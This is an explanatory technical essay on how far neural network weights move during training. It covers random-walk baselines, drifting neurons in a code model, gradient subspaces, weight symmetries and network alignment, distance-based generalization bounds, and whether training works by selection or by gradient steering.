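Suppose a weight moves up or down by η at each step, with equal probability and independently of earlier steps. After two steps it is back at its start half the time and 2η away the other half, so its mean squared distance from the start is 2η². Each further step adds another η² on average, because it is as likely to go in one direction as the other, wherever the weight is. After D steps the typical distance from the start is η√D, while the path length is ηD. With 10,000 steps of 0.001, the path length is 10 and the typical distance is 0.1.

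A matrix with millions of weights contains millions of such walks. Their differences average out, so the root-mean-square displacement per weight is very close to η√D in every run. A larger displacement means that individual weights tended to keep moving in the same direction, and a smaller one means that their steps tended to cancel out.

The path can be much straighter without noise from random batches. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* gives an example, using a network with only 83 weights that was trained on all its data at every step.

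Noise usually acts together with a pull towards lower loss. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyzes a random walk in a quadratic bowl, where every step also moves the weights towards the minimum by a fixed fraction of their distance from it. Its formulas give the following distances for a walk that starts at the minimum, takes random steps of length 1 and is pulled back by 0.1% of its distance from the minimum at each step.

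| Steps | Free random walk | Walk with a 0.1% pull | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 20.8 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 22.4 | 0.22 |

The pull hardly matters at first, but it eventually balances the noise. In a space with very many dimensions, the walk then wanders indefinitely at a nearly fixed distance from the minimum, here 22.4.

### A code model's weights

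Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, compares real weights with this baseline, using 35 checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming code. The checkpoints come from a pretraining run of about 485,000 steps, in which the learning rate stayed at 0.0003 after a short warm-up. The weight measurements cover the three matrices of the fully connected block in one of the model's 24 layers.

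Wilam assumes an Adam-family optimizer, which moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step. The path length per weight is then 0.0003 times the number of steps. The longer measurements cover gaps of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, and the table uses 25,000 for them.

| Gap between checkpoints | Path length per weight | Random-walk distance | Measured share of that distance | Displacement per weight |
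|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.3 | 0.0095 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.0048–0.0064 |
| 25,000 steps, early in training | 7.5 | 0.047 | 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 25,000 steps, late in training | 7.5 | 0.047 | 0.30 | 0.014 |

Over 25,000 steps late in training, a typical weight travelled a total distance about 530 times its net displacement. For a free random walk, the ratio would be 158. Wilam concludes that successive steps partly cancel, increasingly so as training goes on, and describes the movement as a walk confined to a shrinking region.

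The early measurements alone don't support describing this as a confined walk. A confined walk should fall further below the baseline as the gap grows, but the early ratio is about the same for 25,000 steps as for 1,000. A free walk with steps somewhat shorter than 0.0003 would give the same result, and the steps may have been that short, since OpenCoder's developers did not state which optimizer or how much weight decay they used. The evidence for confinement is the ratio's later fall from 0.65 to 0.30, which doesn't depend on the exact step size as long as it stayed about the same throughout training.

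The region can't have stayed around the early weights either. The norms of the three matrices grew by 81%, 89% and 83%, and a norm can't grow by 81% unless the weights move by at least 81% of their original norm. The weights therefore moved far over the whole run, even though they moved less over any 25,000 steps late in training than a random walk would have.

### Behavior settles before the neurons do

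Wilam also tracked which neurons (hidden units) the model used for 169 pieces of the Python language, such as the keyword "for" or the function "len". The carriers of a piece are the 5% of neurons (7,373 of 147,456) that respond most strongly to it compared with the same word in another role, such as inside a comment.

For 16 of the pieces, the grammar largely determines what comes next at certain places, such as the colon in the first line of a loop. The model's loss at these places stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the model came to depend more on the current carriers. At the first checkpoint, removing them raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing the same number of random neurons did. This difference was 0.25 nats at the 4% mark and 0.40 at the end.

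For all 169 pieces, the set of carriers kept changing throughout training. Two measurements at the same checkpoint differ on 16% of the carriers, so Wilam subtracts this noise from every change. After this correction, over intervals of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, 40% of the carriers changed at the 4% mark and 30% changed late in training. By the end, only 14% of the carriers from the 4% mark were still in the set, and the effect of removing that old set was statistically indistinguishable from that of removing random neurons.

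About 57% of the neurons that left a set returned at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were outside the set at the same time. The full set never reassembled, so each set seems to be a changing sample from a lasting pool of suitable neurons.

Wilam had predicted that the carriers would settle. To test whether the method could have missed this settling, Wilam added artificial settling to the data. The method detected 99% of the abrupt cases, but it couldn't detect gradual settling that began in roughly the last half of training.

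The weights feeding the carriers moved as far as those of random neurons in the same layer, to within 1.4%, so distance doesn't indicate which neurons matter for a given piece of Python. Wilam considers five explanations for the turnover. One is free diffusion by gradient noise, but that would continue at a steady speed under a constant learning rate, and the turnover slowed. The best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training moves among them, but Wilam doesn't explain what confines the movement or why the confinement tightens. These findings come from one training run, and the results on loss come from only 16 pieces of Python.

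### Distance that grows like a logarithm

Long before this, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) found in *Train longer, generalize better* that image classifiers move away from their initial weights slowly. During the first phase of training, when the learning rate is high, the displacement grew like the logarithm of the number of steps. Between step 100 and step 10,000, a logarithm only doubles, while a random walk's displacement grows tenfold.

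They explain this with a random walk across a rough landscape. If the height of the hills in the way grows in proportion to the distance d, and the time to get past a hill grows exponentially with its height, then reaching distance d takes about exp(d) steps, so the distance after t steps is about log t. The explanation relies on noise, and in their networks the average step was typically orders of magnitude smaller than the random variation around it.

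Hoffer and colleagues suggested that networks trained with large batches often did worse on new images because their weights didn't move as far. For the same number of passes through the data, a larger batch means fewer steps. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, computed the batch normalization statistics on small groups of images, and trained for as many steps as with small batches. The large-batch networks then did as well as the small-batch ones. The extra distance may have helped, but these changes affected more than distance, so the experiment doesn't show that distance was the cause.

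Later measurements suggest that the weights' displacement doesn't always grow logarithmically. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reports that the weights spread faster than a random walk early in training and more slowly later. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021), the weights of pretrained image networks kept moving after performance had stopped improving, and their squared displacement grew as a power of the number of steps.

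A free random walk can also describe training well. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) examines language models further trained with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score better. The squared displacement of the large weight matrices grew in proportion to the number of steps, as it would in a free random walk. The displacement of the much smaller sets of weights that rescale activations grew quickly and then levelled off.

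### Why a random walk can look like a smooth curve

The shape of a training path is also easy to misread. Researchers often plot the path with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the weights vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first two directions usually capture most of the variation, and the plot shows a smooth curve, so training appears to move in an orderly way through a small part of weight space.

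Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove that a long random walk in very many dimensions produces the same picture. The k-th direction accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variation, which is 61% for the first direction and 15% for the second. The position along the k-th direction follows the cosine of πkt/n, where t is the current step and n is the total number of steps. Since cos 2a = 2cos²a − 1, plotting the first two directions against each other gives a parabola.

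They compared this with 150,000 steps of training a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet. The plots from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component accounted for more of the variation than it would in a pure random walk, especially at the end of training. We would expect this if the weights drifted steadily in one direction while also moving at random. A smooth curve alone is therefore weak evidence that the weights moved in a consistent direction, but an unusually large first component does suggest that they did.

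### How much the path turns

Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, measure direction more directly. They take the weight vectors at many checkpoints and average the cosine of the angle between every pair. The average is 1 if the weight vector changes only in length, and it falls as the vector's direction changes. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without two standard training techniques.

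| Training | Average similarity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.764 | about 76% |
| Without momentum | 0.901 | 72.6% |
| Without weight decay | 0.931 | 70.9% |
| Without either | 0.979 | 68.7% |

The networks whose weights changed direction more were also more accurate, but a change in direction isn't sufficient for high accuracy. With AdamW and very strong weight decay, the average similarity was 0.731, while accuracy was only 50.5%.

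Soon after standard training began, the angle between the movements of successive passes through the data exceeded 90 degrees, so each pass partly undid the one before. Singh and colleagues attribute this to directions in which the loss is sharply curved, where one step overshoots the minimum and the next comes back. The two-weight network overshot in this way at its higher learning rate. When they lowered the learning rate of the ResNet-50, the angles fell below 90 degrees again.

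In the Pythia family of language models, the average similarity rose from 0.650 for the smallest model, with 14 million weights, to 0.815 for the largest, with 12 billion. Singh and colleagues show that very wide networks keep nearly the same weight direction even if they learn features, for the same reason that their relative distance tends to zero. The higher similarity therefore doesn't mean that the large models learned less.

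They also tested whether late changes of direction are necessary by freezing all the weights in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 except the 1,376 batch normalization weights, about 0.5% of the total. Freezing the other weights from the start gave an accuracy of 54.8%, compared with 91.2% for full training. Freezing them after 40 of the 160 passes through the data came within 2 points of full training, and freezing them after 80 passes came within 1 point. Most of the movement in the second half of training was therefore unnecessary for accuracy, although the batch normalization weights still had to adapt.

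### The largest part of each step

If much of the movement is unnecessary, we can try to remove it. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, 2018) found that after a short period of training, the gradient lies almost entirely in the few directions in which the loss curves most steeply, about one per class. This suggested that learning might also happen in those directions.

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer. They trained each normally until about 95% of the gradient's length lay in the dominant directions. From then on, one copy kept only the dominant part of every step, and another kept only the rest. The first copy stopped learning, and its loss slowly rose. The second learned as well as the original network, although it discarded the larger part of each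 step. The convolutional network was only about 53% accurate on its training data at the switch, so the result isn't limited to the end of training.

They explain the result with a loss of ½(1000x² + y²), a valley that is steep in x and slopes gently in y. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slopes are 10 and 0.5, so 99.9% of the gradient's length lies along x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. Noise from the random batches keeps moving x away from zero, and the steep slope keeps bringing it back. At the learning rate in their example, x moves back and forth over a total distance of nearly 5 in the next 1,000 steps but ends within 0.05 of zero. The lasting progress comes from y, which falls by only about 0.05.

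When Song and colleagues switched from random batches to the full data set, the gradient quickly left the dominant directions. At high learning rates, the gradient returned to them even without noise, because the weights overshot and oscillated across the loss valley. Updating the weights with only the dominant part of the gradient failed in that case too, and it also failed with Adam.

Several later papers support this division. In *BSFA* (2025), scaling the dominant part mainly affected stability, and scaling the rest affected the speed of learning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the dominant part from the first step onward. Accuracy often matched or exceeded that of ordinary SGD, but training frequently diverged at larger learning rates, so the dominant part seems to help keep training stable. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions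 in Local SGD* (2026) found the same split when several copies of a network train separately and regularly average their weights. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives, for a quadratic loss, the step sizes at which each part lowers the loss on average.

The part of each step that Song and colleagues removed made up most of the step, but not most of the displacement. Networks trained with only this part stayed close to where they were at the switch, because the movements cancelled out.

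Displacement can still contain a lot of noise from the gently sloping directions, where little pulls the weights back. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that these directions eventually dominate the path of a random walk in a bowl, even if there are relatively few of them. *What a Weight Update Buys* provides some evidence of such noise in language models. Over two long stretches of Olmo-3-7B's pretraining, the weights moved by more than a third of their norm. Per unit of distance, moving in the directions they took changed the model's next-word probabilities 0.78 and 0.95 times as much as moving in a random direction. The measure covers only small movements from the start of each stretch, so it doesn't mean that pretraining taught the model nothing.

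## When weight distance and change of function disagree

In the code model and the image classifiers, many steps cancelled out, so the weights moved little overall. Weights can also end far from their initial values without changing the function the network computes. Conversely, networks very close to a single initialization can fit completely different labels.

### Rescaling and reordering neurons

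A ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 contributes x to the output for a positive input x, and 0 otherwise. With weights of 10 and 0.1 it contributes the same amount, because its activation is ten times as large and its outgoing weight is a tenth as large. The Euclidean distance between the two settings is 9.0, and weights of 100 and 0.01 would be 99 from the original pair.

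Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this rescaling to criticize the idea that networks generalize well because training ends in flat regions of the loss. Any positive factor works, so each setting of the weights belongs to an infinite family of settings that compute the same function. They proved that for any chosen curvature, the loss is more sharply curved than that at some settings in the family. If the neuron's target at input 1 is 1, the largest curvature of the squared loss is 2 at the weights (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), yet both networks perform identically on new inputs.

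The neural tangent kernel at this input also rises from 2 to about 100, so the two networks would learn differently if trained further. Gradient flow can't move the weights from one setting to the other, because it keeps the difference between the squared weights constant.

Batch normalization also makes the scale of the weights irrelevant, because it divides a unit's activations by their standard deviation. Incoming weights of (3, 4) and (6, 8) therefore give the same output although they are 5 apart.

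Ordinary training makes such weights grow. Because the loss doesn't change when they get longer or shorter, the gradient is perpendicular to them, and a perpendicular step always lengthens a vector. Without weight decay, a weight vector of length 5 that takes 100 such steps of length 0.5 ends with a length of 7.07, whatever direction the steps take it. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, build on a result by Li and Arora (2019) to prove that one can replace a constant learning rate and weight decay with an exponentially rising learning rate and a matching weight decay schedule. Both runs compute the same function at every step, but the weights in the second run become orders of magnitude larger.

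Comparing only the directions of weight vectors removes differences in overall length, but it requires a baseline. Singh and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.374 between two independent random initializations of ResNet-50, before any training. The similarity came from the weights of the normalization layers, which usually all start at 1.

Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their weights, also leaves the output unchanged, because the next layer adds the same terms in a different order. If one neuron has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the other has −1 and 2, swapping them moves the weights a distance of 5.83. Shuffling all the neurons in a wide layer with independent random weights moves its weight matrix by about 141% of the matrix's norm.

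A single training run is unlikely to reorder a network's neurons, so reordering matters little when measuring how far the network has moved from its initial weights. It matters much more when measuring the distance between two networks that started from different random weights.

### Aligning two networks

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, counted the ways to reorder a network's hidden units without changing its function. A fully connected network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 of them, and ResNet-50 has about 10^55109.

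Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth et al., 2022) tested a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues (2021) that most networks trained with SGD would lie in a single low-loss region if their neurons were in the right order. Its fastest method tries to reorder one network's neurons to minimize the Euclidean distance between its weights and another network's. Finding the best order is intractable for deep networks, so the method reorders one layer at a time until this no longer reduces the distance. This usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

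Suppose network A has the two neurons from the swap above, (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and network B has (−1.1, 2) and (3, 1.2). The networks are 5.87 apart before alignment and 0.22 after. But if B's second neuron were (30, 0.12), which computes the same function as (3, 1.2), the aligned distance would be 27, because reordering doesn't undo rescaling.

Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random weights and measured the barrier between them, as Frankle and colleagues had done for copies that started from the same weights. On MNIST, alignment removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, it removed the barrier between wide versions of ResNet-20 but not between standard-width ones. On ImageNet, it lowered the barrier by 67%.

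A better order may exist that the search didn't find, so the remaining barriers don't refute the conjecture. Ainsworth and colleagues think it more likely that reordering is only part of the explanation, at least for narrow networks. They also couldn't connect networks early in training, although they cite Benzing and colleagues (2022), who connected networks at initialization using an order found at the end of training. By hand, they constructed two low-loss solutions that no reordering can connect, so the single region, where it exists, depends on SGD as well as on the architecture.

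Merging more than two networks is harder. The original algorithm repeatedly aligns one network to the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average need not have a low loss. The paper proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on.

Some of the separate regions that different runs reach seem to be the same region with the neurons reordered. Counting them as different solutions because they are far apart or separated by a barrier would overstate how many functions training can produce.

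### Different features, same output

Rescaling and reordering leave a network's features essentially unchanged. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies weight changes that also alter the features. Its main model is a two-layer linear network with output W₂W₁x. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse changes the hidden activations but not the output.

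For example, suppose W₁ and W₂ both start as the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so each input passes through its own hidden unit. Now add the second input to the first hidden unit, and subtract the second hidden unit from the first output to compensate:

W₁ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and W₂ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

The output is unchanged for every input, but the inner product of the hidden activations for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) has gone from 0 to 1. The weights have moved by 1.41.

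Braun and colleagues took such networks on long random walks through the weight settings that solve a task, keeping the output fixed. A linear readout fitted to the initial hidden activations soon stopped working. The researchers imposed these walks, so the result shows that such drift is possible, not that training causes it. The behavior of Wilam's code model is consistent with this kind of drift, since the model kept changing which neurons it used for a piece of Python after its loss on the tested pieces had settled.

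Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then changed its weights so that its activations on 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. Under the usual definition, this change would count as feature learning, but the new features did not help with the task.

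Networks that compute the same function can differ in how well they tolerate noise. Among the linear networks that solve a task, those least affected by random changes to the weights have small hidden activations and output weights. The training data fully determine the similarities between inputs in these networks, so requiring a network to tolerate such noise as well as possible would rule out arbitrary features like the elephants.

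In experiments with ReLU networks, adding neurons with outgoing weights of zero left the output unchanged but made the network more sensitive to later changes in its weights. Large weights on pixels that are blank in every training image did not affect the outputs on those images, but they increased the error on images with added noise. Whether two networks compute the same function can therefore depend on the inputs considered.

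### Every labelling within a short distance

Suppose a linearized network starts with an output of zero on n training examples, each of which has a label of 1 or −1. By the displacement formula for very wide networks, fitting the labels y requires a squared displacement of yᵀΘ⁻¹y. This is at most the squared length of y divided by λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Every labelling has a squared length of n, so

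‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ √(n/λ)

If the kernel matrix is invertible, λ is positive, and all 2ⁿ labellings have a perfect fit within this distance of the same initialization.

For the two-example matrix used earlier, λ is 1, so the limit is √2, or about 1.41. If the initial weights have a norm of 1,000, each of the four labellings can be reached by moving the weights at most about 0.14% of that norm.

As the number of examples increases, the number of possible labellings grows much faster than the distance the weights must move to fit them. Take 100 examples, each with a kernel value of 2 with itself and 1 with every other example. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is 1, so all 2^100 labellings, about 1.3 × 10^30, can be fitted within a distance of 10 from the initial weights, or 1% of their norm. Multiplying the output by 100 reduces that distance to 0.1, and every labelling can still be fitted.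 A real network can also fit these labellings if it is wide enough, or its output scale large enough, for the linear approximation to hold over that distance.

Starting from the same initial weights, a small displacement was enough to produce any set of outputs on the training examples, and the labels determined which set training produced. A small displacement therefore doesn't mean that the initial weights largely determined the outputs.

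A tighter limit on distance does exclude labellings. Within a distance of 5, the same network, trained on 100 examples, can fit only labellings in which at most six examples have a different label from the rest. There are about 2.5 billion of these, a tiny fraction of the total. In this sense distance can measure capacity, the range of functions a network can fit, provided we compare the distance with the kernel.

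### Distance as a measure of capacity

Networks with more weights than training examples can fit random labels, yet they often generalize well when trained on real ones. This may be because training uses only part of their capacity. *Generalization in Deep Networks* proposes measuring that part by the weights' distance from their initial values instead of from zero.

The paper argues against measuring the weights' distance from zero. An untrained network hasn't seen any data, so its error on a training set is a good estimate of its error on new inputs, however wide it is. But the norms of its weight matrices grow with width, so a measure based on them would wrongly predict a larger gap between training and test error for wider networks.

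In experiments on networks with four hidden layers, displacement mostly stayed constant or fell as the networks widened. This matched the observation that wider networks don't generalize worse. The paper also proves, for linear networks only, a limit on capacity at a fixed displacement that hardly depends on width.

But displacement grew with the amount of data. In a follow-up paper, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) examined how this growth affects bounds on test error. They trained fully connected networks of width 1,024 on MNIST with SGD, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a wide margin. The table shows how several quantities changed with the number of training examples, m.

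| Quantity | Growth with m | Factor for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | at least m^0.4 | 2.5 |
| Product of the matrices' spectral norms | m | 10 |
| Bounds on the error | at least m^0.68 | 4.8 |
| Actual test error | m^(−0.43) | 0.37 |

As the number of training examples m increased, the networks improved but the bounds became looser, because the norms and distances in the bounds' numerators grew faster than the square root of m in their denominators. This was less of a problem with larger batches.

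Nagarajan and Kolter also tried to replace the initialization with a better reference point. If networks with the same initialization ended close together after training on different samples of data, one could measure distance from the middle of that group. But the distance between two such networks also grew with the amount of data.

Nagarajan and Kolter then questioned the method behind these bounds, uniform convergence, which limits the gap between training and test error for every function in a set at once. They prove that in several examples, including a linear classifier and a wide ReLU network, this method gives no useful bound even when the set contains only functions that training produces. Trained networks have a test error of at most ε, but the best uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. For a network with 1% error, the bound would be at least 99%. Such networks seem to learn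 decision boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities, and the bound has to allow for the worst of these. The proof doesn't rule out useful bounds for training with explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), still calls displacement a key part of how training restricts a network, but leaves open whether it is enough to explain generalization. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), bounds based on weight norms are generally vacuous, meaning too large to guarantee anything, and sometimes correlate negatively with generalization.

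Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained useful generalization bounds by measuring distance differently. For each hidden unit, they multiply the distance its incoming weights have moved by the size of its outgoing weight, then add up the products. This *path norm* counts a unit's movement only to the extent that the output depends on that unit.

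For example, suppose only one unit in a layer of 10,000 moves, by a distance of 1, and all the outgoing weights are 0.01. The path norm is 0.01. Earlier bounds multiply the Frobenius distance of the whole layer, which is 1, by the norm of all the outgoing weights, which is also 1. The result is 1, or 100 times the path norm.

Lei and Xie trained two-layer networks with up to 262,144 hidden units to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, and with up to 131,072 to tell airplanes from cars. Their bounds stayed below 1, the largest possible value of the loss they used. This is an improvement, but only for two-layer networks on two-class tasks. Their measure, the path norm from the original weights, also isn't fully independent of scale. Rescaling the neuron with weights (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) gives a path norm of 0.9, smaller than the Euclidean distance of 9.0, but a fully scale-independent measure would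 give zero.

Zhang and Louis show how unstable the ordinary path norm, measured from zero, can be in deeper networks. When they trained ResNet-50 on small samples of Fashion-MNIST using SGD with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the norm was around 100,000. Adam at the same rate gave around 0.1, and lowering Adam's rate to 0.001 raised the norm to at least 100,000 again. The test error barely changed throughout. They didn't test Lei and Xie's version, but they report similar instability in several other measures, including spectral distances.

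Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should depend on the optimizer, since different optimizers can lead to different functions, but they object to measures that change by orders of magnitude when performance doesn't. They favor measures of the function itself, such as a bound based on the probability that random weights would fit the training data. That bound correctly ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty. But it doesn't depend on how a network trains, so it can't show whether feature learning helped.

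### Alternatives to Euclidean distance

No single measure avoids all of these problems. The table compares four alternatives.

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after alignment | Both sets of weights and a search for matching neurons | Rescaling, and whether the remaining difference affects the output |
| Spectral distance of each layer | Both sets of weights | Whether the data contain the most affected direction, and whether another layer compensates |
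| Fisher distance | Gradients on many inputs, at many points along a path | Changes in features that leave the output the same |
| Disagreement of predictions | Held-out inputs, but no access to the weights | Changes in features or confidence, and behavior on other kinds of input |

Feature learning in wide μP networks showed up in the spectral distance but barely in the Frobenius distance. But spectral distance depends only on the weights, so rescaling a neuron also changes it, even when the network's function stays the same.

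Fisher distance measures each small step by how much it changes the output. With the squared loss, the squared length of a step δ is the average of (∇f(x) · δ)² over the inputs. Dinh and colleagues describe this general approach, in which a step's length depends on its starting point in weight space. Steps that leave the function unchanged have zero length, so moving the ReLU neuron from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) along the curve where the product of its weights stays at 1 covers a Fisher distance of zero.

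For the two-example network, fitting any of the four labellings gives a Fisher distance of 1 from the initial weights, because each changes both outputs by 1. The Euclidean distance is 0.82 for equal labels and 1.41 for opposite ones, because opposite labels are harder to fit with this kernel. Fisher distance is the better measure of how much the function changed, and Euclidean distance is the better measure of how far the weights had to move to change it.

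Fisher distance can still be positive between two networks that compute the same function. The neurons (3, 1) and (−1, 2) respond to inputs of opposite sign, so any gradual swap changes a ReLU network's output along the way, even though the final function is the same. The shortest path between two distant networks is also difficult to find. Researchers could measure the length of the training path instead, but that would include every oscillation that later cancelled out.

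Disagreement depends only on the final predictions, so it avoids the difficulties with paths and symmetries. It is most informative for comparing two trained networks, because networks with the same accuracy can make different predictions. Two networks that are each 90% accurate may disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the test inputs. Disagreement is much less useful for measuring how far a network has moved from its initialization. On a task with ten equally common classes, an untrained network is right about 10% of the time, so an accurate trained network will disagree with it on about 90% of inputs, whether training was lazy or changed every feature.

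## What distance shows about selection and steering

The inference from distance is that a network ending near its initial weights was steered there, and that one ending far away came out of a wide search. Whether this inference works depends on what "wide search" means. It can mean at least four things, and distance tracks each differently.

### Four meanings of a wide search

*Networks visited* is the number of weight settings that a run passes through. Gradient descent visits one new setting per step, regardless of the step's length.

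*Candidates compared* is the number of settings whose scores affect which one the procedure keeps. Training took the two-weight network through three settings in two steps without comparing them, because the slopes at the current weights determined each step. Researchers often add a comparison afterwards. Das and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on validation images, so if they checked once per pass, they chose from 300 candidates.

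*Functions within reach* are the functions that training could have produced from the same initial weights with different data.

*Independence from the start* is the extent to which training runs with the same data but different initial weights end with the same function.

| | Lazy network | Feature-learning network | Code model's long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative distance | Near zero | Large in shallow networks, near zero in very wide deep ones | At least 81% for each matrix measured |
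| Networks visited | One per step | One per step | About 485,000 |
| Candidates compared during training | None | None | None |
| Functions within reach | Any training labels, using fixed features | Any training labels, using features that can change | Not measured |
| Independence from the start | Complete at infinite width if the initial output is zero | Complete at infinite width, partial in ordinary networks | Not measured (one run) |

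The entries for training labels assume a network with enough weights to fit them. The bottom row counts against the inference, because infinitely wide networks can be completely independent of the random draw both when their weights hardly move and when their weights move by more than their initial norm.

### Where distance is informative

Within a single run, displacement usually rises with the number of networks visited, but less than proportionally. *What a Weight Update Buys* found that, over windows within Olmo-3's pretraining, displacement grew as the number of steps to the power of 0.35 to 0.42. At those exponents, ten times as many steps give only 2.2 to 2.6 times the displacement, and ten times the displacement would take roughly 240 to 720 times as many steps. For windows longer than 400,000 steps, which reached back to the early part of the run with a high learning rate, displacement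 grew linearly with the number of steps.

The relation can fail completely between runs. For example, a smaller output scale made the one-weight model move much farther without adding any alternatives.

Distance from the initial weights is more useful for showing which functions a network can reach, because a limit on that distance rules out some labellings of the data if the kernel and output scale are fixed.

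We might judge whether two networks were independent from the start by comparing their final distance with the distance between two random initializations. Independent random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so two initializations of equal norm lie about √2 times that norm apart. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked this in versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that supposedly differed from the original only in their initial weights. The weights it compared were about this far apart before training, but after one step they exactly matched the original's, apparently because something had reset them.

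These networks therefore shared both their effective starting weights and their data order with the original. Yet by step 143,000 they were about as far from it as networks trained with a different data order, so their final distance could not be used to detect the shared start.

Random labels provide another counterexample. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained image networks from different initial weights on the same random labels. The networks made different predictions on test images, unlike networks that had learned to generalize. Earlier experiments found that networks move farther from their initial weights when more of their training labels are wrong. Together, these results suggest that networks can move farther from their initial weights and still learn functions that depend more on those weights, though nobody measured both distance and dependence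 in the same experiment.

A large displacement is still some evidence against lazy training. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) interprets the large relative distances in its language models this way. It also reports large changes in their hidden states, which are better evidence because weights can grow without changing the function. At the same training step, networks trained with Adam were far from those trained with other optimizers in both weights and hidden states, so the optimizer also affects where a network ends up when it moves far from its initial weights.

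### How much blind selection could explain

Random labels also let us calculate how much a training procedure has to get right. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's training images with random ones from the same ten classes and kept the training settings they had used for the true labels. Inception, a convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights, fitted all the random labels, and its test accuracy was 9.8%, no better than chance. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

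The following figures are calculated, not measured. One bit of selection halves the set of possibilities, so picking the best of N random candidates yields log₂ N bits. A run of 256 passes with a batch size of 128 visits about 100,000 networks, and picking the best of that many random candidates yields about 17 bits. A random label with ten possible values contains 3.32 bits, so fitting 50,000 such labels takes about 166,000 bits.

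If the labels don't influence which networks the run visits, each network gets about 5,000 of the 50,000 labels right, with a standard deviation of 67. The best of 100,000 such networks would get roughly 5,290 right, an accuracy of 10.6%, so selection alone can't explain a perfect fit.

Selection over many rounds can yield far more bits, because each round builds on the last winner. Keeping the better of two variants at each of 100,000 steps can yield up to 100,000 bits, which is still too few, but keeping the best of four can yield up to 200,000. The calculation therefore rules out a single blind choice, but not all selection over many rounds.

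Gradient descent uses the labels more directly. A batch of 128 random labels contains about 425 bits, and each label determines which way its image pushes the weights. After one pass through the data, every label has influenced the weights. The gradient supplies the direction, so gradient descent doesn't have to find it by comparing networks.

All this concerns how training fits the data, but many networks fit equally well, and selection might still describe which of them training produces. According to the *volume hypothesis*, among these networks, those that generalize well occupy much more of weight space than those that don't, so training is more likely to find them. If so, guess-and-check, a pure form of selection that draws random weights until a network fits the training data, should generalize about as well as gradient descent.

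Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, favor the moderate view that the architecture makes simple functions common and the optimizer finds regions of low loss roughly in proportion to their size. They think training probably does not sample exactly as Bayesian inference would.

They also estimated the chance that a network drawn from Pythia-31M's initialization distribution would behave almost exactly like the trained model. It was about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, or 1.2 billion bits. Their method tends to underestimate such probabilities, and matching one model's behavior is much harder than matching its loss. Even so, selecting among a million random draws would provide only 20 bits. So the volume hypothesis can describe where training tends to end, but training can't get there by random drawing.

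This estimate depends on the weights' distance from zero, not from their initial values. The initialization distribution is a bell curve around zero, so a weight that ends five standard deviations out instead of one has a probability density about 160,000 times lower, a difference of 17 bits per weight. A random draw is thus much less likely to produce a network whose weights have grown, whether or not the growth helped the network.

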